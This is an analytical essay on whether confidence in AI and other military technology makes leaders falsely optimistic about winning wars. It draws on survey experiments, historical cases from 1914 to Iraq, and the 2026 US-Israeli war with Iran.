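*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey participants.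 In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether an adviser deserved trust. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. This information made almost no difference to the public. But the cadets failed to follow correct advice from the AI about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent, although some people may simply have felt sure of their first answer.

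Training is only one possible explanation for these results. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice answers correct, compared with 52 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but could not randomly assign people to attend West Point.

Senior officers and political leaders might also respond differently. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a 2023 survey experiment at two American war colleges that tested how nine features of AI-enhanced weapons affected service members' willingness to work with them. Like the aircraft task, the experiment concerned trust in a particular tool. A leader could be sceptical of each AI recommendation and still believe that his country's AI would win the war. Conversely, a leader who trusted AI too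 much might accept a mistaken forecast of defeat and decide not to fight.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment varies people's belief in an AI advantage and measures their willingness to start a war. The CSIS crisis games, run as a randomised trial in early 2023, came closest, but they varied what players knew about a rival's AI rather than whether players believed their own was better.

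An experiment in RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention. The dissertation also presents a mathematical model in which autonomous weapons could encourage war by making success more likely, reducing war's economic costs or increasing its political benefits. The model shows how these incentives could work, but not whether leaders would overestimate them.

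Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, used three survey experiments to study how different degrees of machine autonomy affect Americans' views, including their support for using force. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, an earlier experimental study, found that drones had "important but nuanced" effects on that support. A weapon can make war more acceptable to the public by keeping soldiers out of danger, even if nobody misjudges who would win. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI because they can show how people make decisions under pressure.

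A direct test would need to begin before any fighting, while a peaceful settlement was still available. Researchers could give every team the same information about the two sides' forces and set the true chance of victory at 50 percent. They would then randomly assign teams to three groups. The first would hear about promising trials of their own side's AI that did not change the true odds, the second would hear equally promising news about a conventional weapon, such as a longer-range missile, and the third would hear no such news. Without the missile group, the researchers could not tell whether an effect was specific to AI or would follow good news about any weapon.

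Each team would estimate its chance of winning and its likely losses, state the worst settlement it would accept, and then choose whether to attack. The researchers could compare these estimates with the true odds, which they could not do in the cyber game. They could also vary whether the rival believed in the AI advantage, since a shared belief may make a settlement easier.

To address Fey and Ramsay's objection, the researchers would also tell teams planning to attack that their rival was willing to fight, and let them reconsider. If the teams then lowered their estimates and settled, their false optimism would not have been enough to cause a war. If they kept their high estimates and attacked more often than the other teams, the experiment would support the warning about AI.

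Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of teams attacked without the news about AI and 20 percent attacked with it. At the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With five players per team, that means about 1,000 people per group, compared with 580 in the whole cyber game. Surveying individuals would be cheaper, but they might be less attentive. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with an identical survey, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of survey respondents.

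## What past wars and the 2026 war with Iran show

The argument about AI leans on history as well as experiments, and writers return most often to 1914.

### Germany in 1914

Germany expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east. Under the Schlieffen Plan, its army would defeat France rapidly and then turn on Russia. O'Hanlon argues in his Brookings commentary that Germany's excellent railways and powerful arms industry made its leaders overconfident, and that this overconfidence led to the plan. The plan depended on railways because many soldiers had to fight on both fronts. Trains had to carry them to the French frontier and then back across Germany before Russia could do much damage.

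Van Evera cites evidence that German military leaders expected a quick victory. The general staff planned to crush France in four weeks and finish off its allies in four months. In May 1914, Major-General Georg von Waldersee rated Germany's chances of a speedy victory in a major European war as very favourable. Kurt Riezler, the chancellor's closest aide, later recalled that the general staff had assured the government that the war against France would be over in 40 days, and said that this assurance "played its part" in German policy.

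Riezler's statement is the most direct evidence linking the hope of a quick victory to the decision to risk war. But he made it afterwards, when, as a civilian official, he had reason to blame the generals. Bavaria's ambassador in Berlin reported at the time, on 31 July, that the general staff looked forward with great confidence to war with France. He was informing his own government, so he had less reason to exaggerate than the Kaiser, who promised departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell.

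Both sides were optimistic. Russians talked of winning in two or three months, and French leaders also expected a swift victory. The Germans stayed confident despite clear evidence that Russia would fight. In mid-July, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought that Russia would probably stay quiet if Austria acted boldly, but Russia mobilised. On 2 August, the day after Germany declared war on Russia, the Bavarian ambassador still found "absolute confidence" in military circles. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a rational government would have lowered its estimate of its chances of winning by then.

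Railways were only one reason for this confidence. German planners also hoped that Britain would not send troops immediately and that Belgium would resist only for show. Nationalist writers told Germans that French soldiers lacked German tenacity. Railways could also contribute to war without making anyone optimistic, because a country that mobilised late might lose the opening battles. Van Evera lists the First World War among the wars that plausibly arose from a real or perceived advantage in moving first. Jagow's remark that Russia was "not now ready to strike" suggests he thought it might be ready later, which is a motive for preventive war.

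### Technology and other sources of optimism

O'Hanlon's other examples give technology very different amounts of weight. The table combines his explanations with Van Evera's evidence on the two earlier wars.

| War | Faith in technology | Other sources of optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 | Pride in German technology | Easy victory over France and contempt for the Soviet state |
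| The United States in Vietnam | Helicopters and strategic bombing | Belief that the enemy would give in first |
| The United States in Iraq, 2003 | Precision weapons | O'Hanlon names none |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | O'Hanlon names none | Quick seizure of Crimea in 2014 |

The table shows what encouraged leaders, but not how much each reason mattered. O'Hanlon cites no evidence for his explanations, and he offers the one about Crimea only as a possibility. In Vietnam, American planners misjudged the enemy's will as well as what their own weapons could do. In 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought 205,000 American troops would be enough, but even the 543,000 that the United States eventually sent were not enough.

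In Iraq, high technology did much of what its advocates had promised. American forces quickly defeated Saddam Hussein's army, but then faced an insurgency that precision weapons could not end. Renic's example of Libya follows the same pattern.

A recent easy victory may predict overconfidence better than a new weapon does. Hitler had beaten France the year before he invaded the Soviet Union, and Putin had taken Crimea with little fighting before he launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. When a government credits its weapons for an earlier victory, it is hard to separate the effect of the victory from the effect of the weapons.

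### Optimism that ends in peace

These cases all ended in war. Van Evera does not count the optimistic governments that stayed at peace, so we can't tell from these cases how much optimism raises the risk of war.

Suppose that 10 of 100 crises ended in war, and that leaders were falsely optimistic in 9 of those 10. If leaders were also optimistic in 81 of the 90 peaceful crises, then 10 percent of the crises with optimistic leaders led to war, and so did 10 percent of the others, so optimism would make no difference. But if they were optimistic in only 18 of the peaceful crises, then a third of the crises with optimistic leaders led to war, compared with about 1 percent of the rest. Someone who studied only the 10 wars would see the same evidence in both cases.

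Van Evera writes that he has never found a use for the rule that researchers should not test a theory of war on wars alone. His method can show how optimism affected a particular decision, such as the one made in Berlin in 1914. But to show that faith in AI raises the risk of war, researchers would have to compare leaders who went to war with leaders who had similar faith in a weapon and stayed at peace.

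The 1991 Gulf War complicates the argument because faith in technology was justified. Lin (2026) attributes the American-led coalition's victory to precision weapons, stealth aircraft and networks that linked sensors to commanders in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. The ground war took 100 hours, and very few coalition soldiers died.

Saddam Hussein was the falsely optimistic leader in that war. In July 1990 he told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. According to Van Evera, Saddam thought his forces could hold their own and that opposition to the war in the United States would reverse American policy. His government also expected the coalition to break up. This corresponds to the case in the bargaining example where A's advantage is real but B does not believe in it. General scepticism about new weapons would have made his mistake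 worse.

According to Van Evera, Japan's leaders seriously doubted they would win when they chose war in 1941, but they saw some chance of victory. They hoped early defeats would demoralise the United States into settling, and their foreign minister expected Germany to beat both Britain and the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Van Evera uses the case to test his theory about shifts in power, not his theory about false optimism.

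In the bargaining model, a government can prefer war even if it thinks it will probably lose. If it puts its chance of winning at 0.3 and its costs at 0.1, it will refuse any settlement worth less than 0.2. A realistic forecast might therefore not have kept Japan at peace. But its leaders did make one serious error that fits the theory that false optimism causes war. They thought a display of force would intimidate Americans, but the attack on Pearl Harbor enraged them.

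### American optimism about new weapons

Americans have often expected too much of new weapons without going to war over them. Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, studies this optimism about missile defences, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and lasers. The US navy, for example, spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which uses electricity to fire projectiles very fast. It cancelled the project in 2021 after finding that the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

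Lin describes psychological, cultural and organisational causes. People tend to need less evidence to accept good news about a weapon they favour than to accept bad news. They also plan for the best case and ignore overruns on earlier projects. American military culture values a "can-do" attitude, and many Americans credit radar and the atomic bomb with winning the Second World War. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that a defence against ballistic missiles was so desirable that its developers would solve any problem that arose. The missile defence programme spent tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a defensive weapon.

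The organisational cause of false optimism is competition for money. The manager of a weapons programme has reason to hide its problems, because a programme that is cancelled early cannot prove its worth. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell whether such a manager believes his own claims. Public praise of a weapon is therefore poor evidence of what officials expect from it, although a president who hears the praise may believe it.

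Lin also discusses the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage because rivals will not catch up. In the early 1970s, the United States deployed missiles that could each deliver several warheads to widely separated targets. American policymakers assumed it would take a generation for anyone to match their ability to miniaturise warheads. The Soviet Union soon built its own version, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both more reason to strike first in a crisis.

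It is unclear whether this fallacy would make a leader more likely to start a war. A government that correctly sees its lead in AI as temporary may feel that it needs to attack before its rival catches up. A government that believes its lead is permanent has no such need, though it may demand more from its rival.

Lin treats AI separately and gives examples of success, including software that helps satellites detect missile launches earlier. He also describes an experimental missile-recognition program trained on images of a single missile viewed at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it worked only about 25 percent of the time, yet it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. In another case, Marines evaded a recognition system by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults.

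A commander who relied on the missile program's own confidence scores would have had no warning that it was failing. But the test revealed the fault, which gave anyone who saw the result good reason to trust the program less.

To reduce excessive optimism, Lin recommends independent technical reviews and teams that challenge a programme's assumptions, early in development and throughout it. He also wants managers with technical training, funding that depends on demonstrated progress, and fixed points for deciding whether to continue or cancel a project. These proposals concern procurement, and Lin does not examine whether officials who oversell a weapon later advise going to war because of it. Governments could review war plans in a similar way, but only if their leaders were willing to listen.

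### American and Chinese hopes of a quick war

*The Real Thucydides Trap* (Rovner, 2026), an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in April, applies the theory of false optimism to China and the United States. The title refers to the political scientist Graham Allison's idea that war is likely when a rising power threatens to overtake the leading one. Rovner sees a different danger in the ancient war between Athens and Sparta. Athens was stronger at sea and Sparta on land, and each hoped to win quickly without facing the other's main forces. The war lasted 27 years, though Athens had only enough money for three years of fighting.

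Rovner thinks China, the stronger land power in East Asia, and the United States, the stronger sea power, have similar hopes. China would attack American satellites and communications and fire missiles at bases across the region. American forces would begin by striking China's command systems.

AI plays a limited part in his argument. He discusses it alongside cyberattacks, surveillance and precision weapons, and writes that it has reinforced ideas Chinese doctrine has emphasised for about 25 years. If he is right, AI has strengthened an old hope of quick victory rather than created a new one. Technology also matters less in his ancient example than he suggests. He argues that Athens and Sparta were too impressed by their own ships and infantry, but in his account their hopes of a short war depended on a slave revolt and help from the Persian navy.

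Rovner's evidence about Chinese views of AI comes from a March 2026 RAND study of publications and statements by China's armed forces. Many of the texts discuss the goal of an AI that could control several kinds of weapons at once and destroy enemy forces rapidly. But an officer might want such a system and still doubt that China could build it, or that it would work against American forces. The passages Rovner quotes do not show how common such doubts are or what China's leaders expect from a war, so they are not enough to support his statement that Beijing believes it can win quickly and decisively.

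Like Mueller, Rovner advises against overselling military technology. He thinks boasting might make Americans overconfident or frighten China into shooting first in a crisis.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI extensively. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said these forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Angelo's *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026) notes that they reportedly also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Vision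 of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives American military figures of 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April.

One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, most of them students. Arquilla (2026) writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that the targeting data predated the school's opening and that nobody checked them against recent satellite images. He blames the pressure to strike quickly. He also argues that bombing failed strategically despite AI's help, but this judgment about how the war went doesn't explain why it began.

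*Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account republished by The Irish Times, provides the fullest evidence on the decision to attack. It reports that on 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Trump that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme in a few weeks. He said that Iran's government would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and might fall to a popular uprising.

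American intelligence analysts reviewed these claims overnight. They thought the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its armed forces, but that the predicted uprising and change of government were unrealistic. The CIA's director called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, warned that a major campaign would use up scarce munitions and that Iran might block the strait. Trump assumed that Iran's government would give in before doing so. Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Trump's intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, warned that killing the supreme leader could bring a more hard-line government to power.

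Trump expected a very quick war and said it would be over within six weeks. By late August, an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members had died in combat-related operations, Ynet reports. The attack had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had succeeded him and the Revolutionary Guard still controlled the country.

The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war. But Iran attacked ships in the strait, and in July the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) shows that the two sides were still exchanging strikes in November, though less intensely than at first. On 4 December, about forty weeks after the war began, Iran still insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait,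 and more tankers had come under attack, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

The 2026 war with Iran is a clearer case of false optimism than many older ones because it does not depend on hindsight. Trump's advisers gave him reasons to doubt a quick victory before he ordered the attack. The government had also carried out the kind of independent review that Lin recommends for weapons. Trump accepted from the review that he should not count on regime change, but he was not persuaded that the war might be long.

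Optimism was not the only motive. Netanyahu argued that delay would let Iran build more missiles and better protect its nuclear programme, which is an argument for preventive war. New intelligence that Iran's leaders would soon meet above ground also encouraged Trump to act quickly. Mutual optimism is harder to establish, because the American accounts contain little about what Iran's leaders expected.

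No known record shows that faith in AI influenced the decision to attack. The Irish Times version of the New York Times account does not mention AI. It traces Trump's confidence to Iran's weak response when the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president without losing anyone. As with Hitler after the defeat of France, recent success seems to have mattered more than any particular technology.

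The account relies on anonymous interviews, so it cannot rule out an influence that nobody mentioned. Trump's confidence in American forces may have included confidence in their software. Stronger evidence of AI's influence would be a briefing before the attack that predicted a short war because AI could find targets faster.

After Khamenei's death, Trump boasted about the "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems" that had found him, as Rovner recounts. On the twelfth day of the war, the American commander, Admiral Cooper, said that his forces were "achieving lethal effects in entirely new ways", a remark the Washington Examiner quotes in its article on AI. Both statements came after the February decision to go to war, so they cannot explain it, but they could raise hopes before another war.
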